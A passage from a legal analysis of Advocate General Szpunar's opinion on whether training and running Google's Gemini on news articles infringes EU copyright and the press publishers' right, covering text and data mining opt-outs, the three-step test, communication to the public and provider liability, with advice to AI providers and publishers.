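Szpunar considers that training involves reproduction, which is probably the least surprising part of his analysis. To train a model, a developer has to download the texts and store them in a dataset. Verfassungsblog also counted formatting and processing the texts during training and testing as part of the copying. EU law treats even a temporary copy as a reproduction, so nobody has to show that the developer kept the articles.

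A developer needs either permission or an exception to train a model on news articles, because training involves copying them. AI companies often reply that a model only learns patterns from text. That may describe the result well, but the developer still made copies to achieve it, just as a student who photocopies a library to learn from it has made copies, however little the student later remembers.

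The exception for temporary copies may help Google with retrieval, but it is less useful for training. It covers only transient or incidental copies, whereas developers may keep a dataset for years and use it for several models.

### Whether the trained model is itself a copy

Szpunar examines the finished model separately from the copies used to make it. He asks whether its parameters contain, in a legal sense, the passages it has memorised. EU law defines reproduction as copying "by any means and in any form", so a person need not be able to read the copy directly.

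In November 2025, two courts ruling a week apart reached opposite results on whether an AI model contains copies of its training material. The High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, because the model did not store them. The Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's models contained reproductions of German song lyrics, because simple prompts could make them produce the lyrics almost word for word. The decisions conflict less than they seem to, because they applied different laws to different evidence. A court could reasonably hold that a model contains only the works it can be made to reproduce in this way.

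This would help few local publishers. A model that processed the invented boathouse article once, among billions of other pages, probably could not reproduce it. It would be more likely to reproduce a news agency report that hundreds of sites carried word for word.

If a model contains copies of the works it can recite, a provider that runs it on servers in Ireland or Finland makes a reproduction in the EU, even if all the training happened in America. A general permission to train under the text and data mining exception might not cover that copy. The exception lets developers keep copies only for as long as the mining requires, and the Munich court held that memorised lyrics in a finished model fall outside it because they do not serve data analysis.

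### Why the text and data mining exception covers training

The directive defines text and data mining as automated analysis that looks for information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Article 4 permits anyone, including for-profit companies, to make copies for this purpose. Szpunar concludes from the exception's wording, context and purpose that it generally covers the training of language models.

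The definition of text and data mining supports the Advocate General's view, since training is an automated analysis that finds correlations between words, and the definition's list of results is not exhaustive. The AI Act supports him too, because it requires model providers to respect opt-outs under Article 4 of the Copyright Directive, which would make little sense if Article 4 did not apply to training. There is also a loose precedent in Hungary, where the Budapest Court of Appeal had already treated large-scale scraping and indexing of websites as text and data mining, according to Mondaq's *AI and the redefinition of law in code*.

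Critics of this reading note that the EU adopted the directive in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, when people mostly associated text mining with tasks like searching medical papers for drug interactions. Such a search produces information about the papers, while a language model produces new text that may compete with its sources. The critics argue that the legislature therefore never considered what authors would lose if the exception covered training. This is a serious objection to the policy but a weaker one to the interpretation, because legislators often use broad terms so that a law will apply to techniques they can't predict. When the EU legislature returned to the subject in the AI Act, it linked the exception to training instead of excluding it.

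The exception applies only if access is lawful and the rightsholder has not reserved their rights. Besides circumvention and pirate sites, the first condition rules out shadow libraries, according to Cornelißen, which offer huge collections of books and papers without the owners' permission. This condition fits well with *ACI Adam* (2014), in which the Court held that the private copying exception does not cover copies from unlawful sources, partly because covering them would encourage piracy.

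### How a publisher can reserve its rights

The second condition is that the owner has not opted out by expressly reserving the use "in an appropriate manner", which for online material includes machine-readable means. Under Szpunar's opinion, a publisher that says nothing has therefore not consented to Gemini retelling its articles, but it has lost the chance to object to training on copyright grounds.

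Courts have disagreed about what form a reservation of rights must take. Mondaq contrasts decisions from Hamburg and Amsterdam, one of which treated a reservation as a declaration to people and the other as an instruction to machines. The approach a court takes determines whether a sentence in a website's terms of use is enough.

Szpunar's answer falls between the two. According to Cornelißen, he expressly accepts Google-Extended in addition to robots.txt. He thinks a reservation in the terms of use may also be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. In his view, uniform standards would be ideal and are being developed.

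Under this approach, whether a plain-language reservation is valid depends on the technology of the day. A crawler in 2021 may not have been able to interpret the sentence "You may not use our articles to train AI", but a language model can now do so easily. A company that sells software able to review contracts would struggle to argue that its own crawler can't interpret that sentence. The approach is sensible, but rights holders and developers will have to argue about what crawlers could do in a particular year, and the hardest disputes will be about old training runs.

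In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta paid for, Biga (2026) argues that the opt-out works only with clear criteria for a valid reservation, which in practice means a standardised, machine-readable format. Developers would benefit most from such a rule, because they could ignore objections in any other format. Rights holders would know how to opt out, but those who had done so in ordinary language would lose their protection.

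Publishers also have difficulty reserving their rights over articles republished on other sites, because they can edit the robots.txt file only on their own. Article 4 refers to owners reserving the use of their *works*, which suggests that a reservation should apply to an article wherever it appears. But a crawler that finds the text on another site cannot easily detect the reservation.

Publishers also need to find out whether developers comply. Cornelißen reports that Szpunar refers them to the AI Act, which requires providers of large models to publish a summary of their training data. That will help large publishers more than small ones. Under the European Commission's template, big developers list only the top 10% of the domains they scraped, by amount of content, so a site about one Hungarian lake could easily be missing from the list even if it was in the data.

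### The three-step test

Even when a use meets an exception's conditions, the three-step test in EU law limits how far courts may take the exception. The test comes from the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, and the directive applies it to text and data mining. An exception must pass all three steps: it may apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with a normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the owner's legitimate interests.

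Szpunar concludes that training passes all three, so the test gives no reason to read the exception more narrowly.

To count as a special case, an exception has to be clearly defined and limited in scope. The law defines text and data mining, and the lawful access requirement and the opt-out restrict the exception further. This step concerns how the law defines the permitted use, so the scale of copying doesn't by itself disqualify the exception. A developer who copies most of the open web is not doing something exceptional in the everyday sense, but an exception for quotation is still a special case even though millions of people quote.

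A copyright exception must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, so it fails if the free use competes with the ways owners normally earn money from their work. This makes point 122 of the opinion awkward for Szpunar. If publishers already sell training licences, selling them looks like a normal way to exploit articles, and a developer who can train for free has less reason to buy one.

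The opt-out is the best answer to this. A publisher that wants to sell training licences can reserve its rights, and the exception then no longer applies to its work. Free training therefore mostly affects owners who haven't tried to sell licences. Some of the deals may also cover things the exception doesn't provide, such as access to a paywalled archive or permission to display articles in answers. The deals therefore don't prove that developers need a licence to train.

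Using the licensing market as evidence could also be circular. Companies may buy licences because they aren't sure whether training is lawful. If a court treated those purchases as proof of a normal market, and therefore held that training needs a licence, the companies' caution would have created the requirement.

Copyright does not protect against competition as such, so a publisher cannot object to training merely because the finished model will compete with the press by writing about the same subjects. If the model's answers copy protected expression, the publisher can object to those answers.

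**No unreasonable prejudice.** Szpunar accepts at point 135 that free training would reduce licensing revenue, so the question is whether the loss to owners is unreasonable. At point 137 he adds that individual licences would involve considerable transaction costs, such as those of finding each owner, negotiating and drawing up a contract.

Suppose, for example, that a developer wants to use text from five million websites, and each site's text is worth €10 to it on average, or €50 million in total. If each contract costs €100 to arrange, contracting with every site would cost €500 million before any site was paid. The developer would sign with a few large publishers and leave out the rest, who would earn nothing whether or not training required permission.

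That is a good argument against individual contracts, but not against payment. A collecting society could charge one fee for all five million sites and divide it among them. If administration cost €2 per site, up to €8 would remain for each. Szpunar seems aware of this, because he says at point 151 that a tariff may be preferable to bilateral licensing where transaction costs are high.

Article 4 of the directive sets no fee for text and data mining, and recital 17 says member states should not provide for compensation to rightholders. The recital's reason is that the harm would be minimal, but it refers to scientific research, so the reason is much less convincing for a commercial chatbot. If the judges thought the prejudice to rightholders was unreasonable without payment, they could narrow the exception, but they could hardly create a fee, which would have to come from the legislature.

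Szpunar's analysis is most open to challenge at its third step. His answer depends on owners being able to refuse without giving up much, which was not always possible. Google introduced Google-Extended only after it had collected the data for Gemini 1.0. Until then, publishers who wanted to refuse had to risk their place in search or rely on a reservation in their terms that the crawler might not have been able to process, so the opt-out protected them less against training in those years than it does now.

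### Google's statement about the opinion

Google began its statement to Reuters by saying that the opinion recognises that EU law permits training on publicly available information. This matches the general direction of Szpunar's view but leaves out his conditions.

"Publicly available" and "lawfully accessible" describe different sets of texts, and neither phrase refers to the opt-out. The table shows how Szpunar's conditions apply to the same copyright-protected article in four places where a developer might find it.

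| Where the developer finds the article | Can anyone read it there? | Does the exception cover the copy? |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher's open site, with no reservation | Yes | Yes |
| The publisher's open site, with a valid reservation | Yes | No |
| Behind a paywall that the developer gets around | No | No |
| An obvious pirate site | Yes | No |

Google's opening sentence is accurate only for the first row. In the second and fourth rows, the article is publicly available, but the exception doesn't allow the developer to copy it. A reader who saw only that sentence would think every public page may be used. Google presumably doesn't mean this, since its statement later mentions the opt-out it offers publishers.

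The word "information" also makes the claim sound less controversial than it is, because the dispute is about copying articles, whereas nobody needs permission to learn from the facts in them.

Google also relies on the provisional part of the opinion, which has the least authority. If the judges find the training questions inadmissible, Google could still cite the Advocate General's reasoning in later cases, which would have some value, but it would have no Court ruling on those questions. It would be more accurate to say that an adviser to the Court thinks EU law generally permits training, subject to lawful access and the owner's right to opt out.

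### What scholars had urged before the opinion

Much of Szpunar's approach resembles what the European Copyright Society asked for in March. He treats training separately from the chatbot's answers and addresses the two questions about answers together. He also distinguishes press publications from authors' works, which the society said the Hungarian court had confused. He considers whether the court's request was too vague but finds it admissible overall.

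Szpunar was less cautious in one respect than the society, which warned that a "rash decision" could push Europe towards a "licensing economy" in which foreign multinationals sell AI as a service, while the problems of creators' consent and the division of revenue remain unsolved. His view of the exception would reduce that risk, since a small European developer could train without paying on text whose rightsholders have not reserved their rights. But he reached it by answering at length two questions that he considers hypothetical, on a case file that the society called "factually murky". No party had submitted evidence of how Google trained a model on its work. His analysis will influence national courts even if the CJEU never adopts it.

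After the hearing, Guadamuz, who has written about AI and text mining since 2012, questioned whether the separation of input and output would last. Szpunar has largely kept it for training. His two conditions concern how the developer obtained a text and whether the owner had objected, and neither depends on what the model later writes. The legality of a copy can depend on the answer only when the copy is made for retrieval. This difference has a practical basis, since a court can judge a retrieval copy together with the one answer it serves, whereas a training copy contributes a tiny amount to billions of answers that nobody has yet requested.

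Advocate General Szpunar agrees with Bonadio and colleagues, whose study Google funded, that the case file doesn't show that Gemini was trained on Like Company's articles. He relies only on the lack of evidence, while they claimed that the dolphin article's date ruled out its use in training. His position is safer because the lawsuit covers other articles too. He was more favourable to publishers on Gemini's output than their study would suggest.

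Biga had defended a similar division between training and answers in September. He argued that copyright still applies to what a trained system generates, so training may not be the best stage to protect creators. He also rejected the usual talk of balance, because easier access to data always means smaller direct benefits for its owners. This usefully corrects the idea that an opt-out satisfies everyone. It also shows the limits of protecting creators only at the answer stage, since a million articles can improve a model that never produces a recognisable copy of any of them.

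### Replies in November

In the comments Reuters carried, the European Publishers Council focused on search and on answers that replace original reporting, where the opinion gives its members arguments they can use. It did not dispute Szpunar's reading of the text and data mining exception. Authors and music companies have more reason to contest his view of training, because they rely on copyright and the exception applies directly to their work.

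Among scholars, Schrepel came closest to answering Szpunar on training. He objected to the order of Szpunar's reasoning but did not argue that Szpunar had misread the exception. In his account, Szpunar first decides what the right covers and then describes the market that results, whereas an economist would start with each side's alternatives to a deal.

That approach produces a less comfortable result for training than the three-step test does. A publisher can now use Google-Extended to refuse training without leaving search, so it loses little by refusing. But a developer also loses almost nothing when one local news site drops out of a dataset of billions of pages, so it has no reason to pay the site to come back. The opt-out lets balatonkornyeke.hu keep its articles out of the next model, but it probably won't earn the site any money.

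## Who is liable for an answer, and what lawyers advise

A free news site that can't expect payment for training has to rely on its claims about Gemini's answers. Even if an answer closely retells an article, Google can also argue that showing one answer to one person does not make the article available to the public, or that the user who asked for the summary, not Google, used the article.

### Whether an answer seen by one person reaches a public

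One condition of making a work available to the public is that people can access it at a place and time they choose. A chatbot easily meets this condition, since users can ask it about an article at any time, from anywhere. Identifying who the public is in this case is harder.

In EU case law, a public means an indeterminate and fairly large number of potential recipients. One reader of one answer is not a public, but the Court counts everyone who could obtain the material, whether or not they do, including people who get it one after another. In *TVCatchup* (2013), a British company streamed television over the internet through a separate connection to each viewer. The Court held that the separate connections made no difference, because a large number of people could watch the same programme.

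Unlike TVCatchup, Gemini composes a new answer each time, so one user may get a close retelling of an article and the next a plain list of facts. This is probably why the Advocate General, according to the CJEU, requires the article's form of expression to be *systematically* recognisable in answers to users' queries about it. Suppose 1,000 people ask Gemini about the invented boathouse article. If nearly all receive a recognisable retelling, anyone who wants the article can get a substitute by asking. If only three do, Gemini may have copied the article three times, but it has not made the article available to whoever asks.

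If the Court keeps to its rule about potential recipients, an obscure local news article should still have a public even when few people ask about it. The relevant fact is what people would get if they asked, and the publisher can test that by asking Gemini repeatedly.

### New public and specific technical means

Like Company had already put its articles online for everyone, so the Court requires more than access by a public. The later use must either involve *specific technical means*, meaning a different method of transmission from the original, or reach a *new public*, meaning people the rightholder did not have in mind when authorising the original publication.

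A rightholder only has to show either that the work was communicated by different technical means or that a new public could access it, whether or not anyone did. Pinsent Masons, a British law firm that wrote about the case before the opinion, described the requirement too strictly when it said rightholders need to show that a new public has accessed their works.

TVCatchup used different technical means because it moved broadcasts from the airwaves to the internet. A publisher would find it harder to argue that Gemini does so, since the news site and the chatbot both reach people over the internet. In *Svensson* (2014), the Court treated a link from one website to another as using the same technical means. Like Company could reply that a system that fetches a page and writes a new text from it works quite differently from a web page, but that difference lies in how the text is produced,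 and the criterion concerns how it reaches people.

The new-public criterion suits Like Company better. Google argues that everyone could already read the articles, so Gemini's answers reach nobody new. *Svensson* supports Google on links, because the Court held that a publisher who leaves a page open to all has all internet users in mind. But in *Renckhoff*, the case about the school that reposted a photograph, the Court held that the photographer had in mind only visitors to the site where he had agreed to its use. People who saw the school's copy were a new public, even though they could have visited the original site for free.

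A close retelling in Gemini is more like the school's copy than a link. When Like Company put its articles online, it expected people to read them on its own pages, next to the advertising that pays for them. A user who reads the retelling in Gemini doesn't visit those pages. A link in the answer is lawful, but it doesn't make the text beside it lawful.

Szpunar first asks whether the chatbot gives access to a public at all, then examines the two criteria together. He concludes that systematic retelling infringes the right as a rule, so he must consider at least one of the criteria met. The conclusion is easy for a paywalled article, because the publisher intended it only for its subscribers.

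*CJEU receives first referral on chatbots and copyright* (2025), a post on the specialist blog IPKat, had reached much the same conclusion, that operating a chatbot probably engages both the reproduction and making available rights if the content is protected and the claimant shows that the output derives from it. The Advocate General's proposal is narrower because, under it, a single recognisable answer can be a reproduction without making anything available.

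### Whether the provider or the user carries out the use

Google can also argue that the user is responsible for an answer, since Gemini writes nothing about an article until a user asks, and the user decides what to ask. If that were right, publishers would usually have nobody to sue, because Article 15(1) exempts private and non-commercial uses by individuals.

An older case, *VCAST* (2017), shows why this argument is weak where the chatbot fetches the article itself. A British company recorded Italian television programmes in the cloud for customers, who chose what to record. The Court did not let the company rely on the customers' right to make private copies, because the company also gave them access to the programmes. A user who asks Gemini about an article also chooses the subject, but Google's system finds the article, copies it and writes the answer.

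According to the CJEU, the Advocate General would hold providers responsible for infringing answers only if the infringing uses are inherent in the providers' business model or if the providers lack credible and effective measures against such uses.

Cornelißen says the required measures are those one can expect from a careful operator. The wording closely resembles that of the Court's judgment in *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), which dealt with when video platforms and file hosts are responsible for infringing material their users upload. The Court held that such a company can be responsible if it knows, or should know, that users generally share protected material illegally on its service and doesn't take the measures expected from a reasonably diligent operator. It can also be responsible if it learns of a specific infringing file and doesn't remove it promptly.

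If the judges carried over the rule about specific files too, a publisher could notify Google of a particular article that Gemini keeps retelling. Google could then stop Gemini from retrieving that article or apply stricter checks to future answers that retell it, though it could hardly delete answers that have not yet been written.

#### What "inherent in the business model" means

It is unclear what has to be inherent in the business model. A chatbot that answers questions about current events has to retrieve news articles, so retrieval is inherent in the service. If that were enough, the provider would be responsible for every infringing answer, whatever it did to prevent them. It makes more sense to ask whether close retelling is inherent. A service that advertised complete versions of the morning's articles, so that users didn't have to visit any newspaper, would meet that condition,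 but a general chatbot that sometimes follows its source too closely probably would not.

On that reading, Google's responsibility depends mainly on the measures it takes to stop Gemini from copying or retelling articles. If Gemini still retells articles systematically, those measures are not effective, so they give Google little defence against a claim over the retelling. They matter more for isolated answers. If one answer in 10,000 copies an article despite a good filter, the answer may still be a reproduction, but Google would probably not be responsible for it.

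A publisher could object that the Advocate General's rule is too generous to providers. Under ordinary copyright law, a newspaper that prints a protected photograph by mistake has infringed, however careful its editors were. The diligent-operator standard comes from cases in which users chose and uploaded the material, whereas a chatbot's provider built the system that selects the article and writes the text. The best argument for the rule is that no provider can check millions of different answers in advance, and a rule that made no allowance for care might lead providers to stop answering questions about the news. But this is a policy argument, and the judges could reasonably decide that a provider that can't control its system's output should be liable for it.

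#### Google's measures

Schrepel reports Szpunar's remark, at point 238, that Google seems to have put appropriate measures in place. That remark may help Google more than any other sentence in the opinion, because it could defeat a claim over an isolated answer even if the answer closely copied an article. But it is only an impression, and the Hungarian court has to decide whether it is correct.

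The claim period, from June 2023 to May 2024, makes that harder, because the measures Google takes today are little evidence of what Bard did in summer 2023. In its statement to Reuters, Google emphasised that publishers can opt out. An opt-out can stop retrieval from sites that use it, but it doesn't prevent Gemini from closely retelling articles from other sites. A filter that compares each answer with its source would be better evidence of care.

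Google will also find it hard to argue that it could not foresee such answers, because its lawyer conceded at the hearing that a chatbot might reproduce existing text. He was answering a judge's question about memorised text, Courthouse News reported. The risk is presumably greater when the article is already in the model's input, so a diligent operator would be expected to guard against it.

### A user who pastes in an article

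A user might copy the whole boathouse article into Gemini and ask for a summary. The Hungarian court's fourth question covers this case. It concerns an instruction that "matches the text contained in a press publication, or which refers to that text", in the translation published by IE-Forum. These two kinds of instruction need separate answers, because a user who pastes in an article supplies the text, while one who only refers to it leaves the chatbot to find it, as the user who asked about the dolphins did.

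The following is an application of the Advocate General's proposal, since his main analysis concerns articles that the chatbot retrieves.

1. **Access.** The chatbot has not fetched anything, so it can't have got around a paywall. If the user is a subscriber, the user had lawful access as well.
2. **Reproduction.** A summary limited to the facts is free. If Gemini retells the article closely, the answer reuses its form of expression, but it doesn't make the original unnecessary for this reader, who already has it. The answer therefore seems to fail the substitution part of the test.
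3. **Making available.** The pasted text stays in the context window for that conversation. Another user who asks about the boathouse doesn't receive it, so no public gains access.
4. **Responsibility.** Summarising a text that the user supplies is an ordinary function, useful for emails and contracts as well as news. Infringement is not inherent in it, and the provider usually can't tell where the text came from or whether the user had permission.

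The provider probably does not infringe the press publishers' right, and neither does a private user. But the provider would infringe if it built its service and business model around copied news, for instance by inviting users to paste in paywalled articles and then showing the summaries to everyone, because it would then be making those summaries available to the public.

The table compares pasting with other things a user might do. It assumes in each case that Gemini's answer retells the article closely.

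| What the user does | Does the answer reach a public? | Who is probably responsible under Article 15? |
|---|---|---|
| Pastes in the article for private reading | No | Nobody |
| Gives a link to the article, or names it | Yes, if others who ask systematically get similar retellings | The provider, unless it took adequate measures |
| Posts the answer on a personal, non-commercial blog | Yes | Nobody, because of the exemption for individual users |
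| Publishes the answer on a commercial news site | Yes | The site's operator |

The publisher has no claim over the blog under the press publishers' right, but the owner of the copyright in the article might have one, because the exemption for individuals in Article 15 does not apply to copyright in general.

### How lawyers read the opinion

Law360, a news service for business lawyers, reported that Google could be liable for "copyright-infringing Gemini responses" and that AI developers should prevent their systems from reproducing news articles. Both statements go a little too far, because Like Company does not claim copyright and the Advocate General asks providers for appropriate measures. A developer that takes such measures would not necessarily be liable if its system occasionally reproduced an article. The advice is still prudent, because a developer that follows it is at less risk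 if the judges are strict.

Schebitz (2026) was more cautious in *Presseverlegerrecht*, published on the German legal portal rechtsanwalt.com on the day of the opinion. He wrote that the Advocate General considers an infringement possible. Schebitz left open which forms of retrieval and reproduction are allowed, and said AI providers need legal certainty about this as much as publishers do. His headline is about whether chatbots are liable for articles, although only the company behind a chatbot can be. He expects the case to set guidelines for the whole industry. The Court's ruling is likely to do that, but the Advocate General's opinion can't because it isn't binding. The portal sells legal consultations alongside the article, including an AI assessment from €29.99, so it gains if readers feel unsure of their legal position.

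The German lawyer Solmecke (2026) wrote *KI-Training, Chatbots und Web-Crawling* for journalists and publishers on the website of DFJV, a German journalists' association. He starts from the premise that language models depend on a constant supply of current, precise and fact-checked writing. One problem he describes is that crawlers copy articles into training databases without permission. The opinion helps his readers least with this problem, because Szpunar considers training generally lawful unless the rightholder has opted out.

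Experts in Poland started from the same premise but were more hopeful. They expect the need for fresh news to push chatbot makers into licensing agreements with publishers, according to Rzeczpospolita. The Advocate General's opinion only partly supports this, because a provider can still report the facts from open pages without a licence.

Several law firms had published their views before 3 November. In Mondaq's *CJEU to rule on AI chatbots and copyright*, the Irish firm William Fry expected the outcome to shape the duties of AI providers across the EU. Baciu Partners sponsored Managing IP's *AI Chatbots and copyright*, whose title includes the question of whether EU copyright law leaves any space for generative AI. If the Court follows Szpunar, the law will leave quite a lot of space, including for factual answers, most training and accidental copying by a careful provider.

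Some of the lawyers and scholars who discuss the case have ties to Google. The German firm Hengeler Mueller represents the company before the Court, according to Chambers' *Hengeler Mueller represents Google in landmark AI copyright case before CJEU*, so its views on the case are those of a party's counsel. Andres Guadamuz, who criticised one of Szpunar's lines of questioning after the March hearing, is the corresponding author of the Google-funded study by Bonadio and colleagues, though this doesn't make his criticism wrong.

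### Advice to AI providers

Cornelißen, who founded a German information site for IT professionals, gives the most practical advice. He discloses that he used AI to help prepare the article. He considers the advice relevant to anyone building a system that retrieves web pages and writes answers from them, whether for customers or for internal company use.

| Advice | Source | Part of the opinion behind it |
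|---|---|---|
| Prevent the system from reproducing news articles | Law360 | Reproduction through the answer, and the provider's responsibility |
| Summarise facts and link to the source | Cornelißen | Facts are free |
| Do not get around paywalls, login areas or blocks on scraping | Cornelißen | Unlawful access |
| Instruct the model not to quote, limit borrowed passages and compare answers with the original | Cornelißen | Appropriate measures by a careful operator |

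Cornelißen notes that the opinion does not specify what appropriate measures are, and he offers the ones in the last row only as obvious candidates. An instruction not to quote takes almost no effort to add, but a model can follow it and still paraphrase an entire article, so a court could doubt that the instruction alone was effective. Comparing each answer with its source is better because it can at least catch long passages that the model has barely changed.

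The link has less legal value than the advice might suggest. It is fair to the publisher and may bring it some visitors, but it doesn't stop an answer from making the article unnecessary for readers. Factual answers are lawful even without a link.

For tools used only inside a company, the advice may be stricter than Article 15 requires. The right covers uses by providers of information society services. A company that builds a research tool for its own staff is probably not providing them such a service, though a firm that sells the same tool to clients probably is. Respecting paywalls and avoiding long extracts is still sensible because the in-house tool can infringe copyright, which is a different reason from the one the opinion gives.

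### Advice to publishers

Lawyers gave publishers fewer practical suggestions. Cornelißen says website operators can use robots.txt to opt out of training, but warns that the new shared signal doesn't cover retrieval.

His point to developers about technical barriers is also useful to publishers. A publisher that blocks scraping avoids the dispute about whether the provider's output filters are good enough, because a filter that reduces an article to plain facts does not remedy unlawful access to it.
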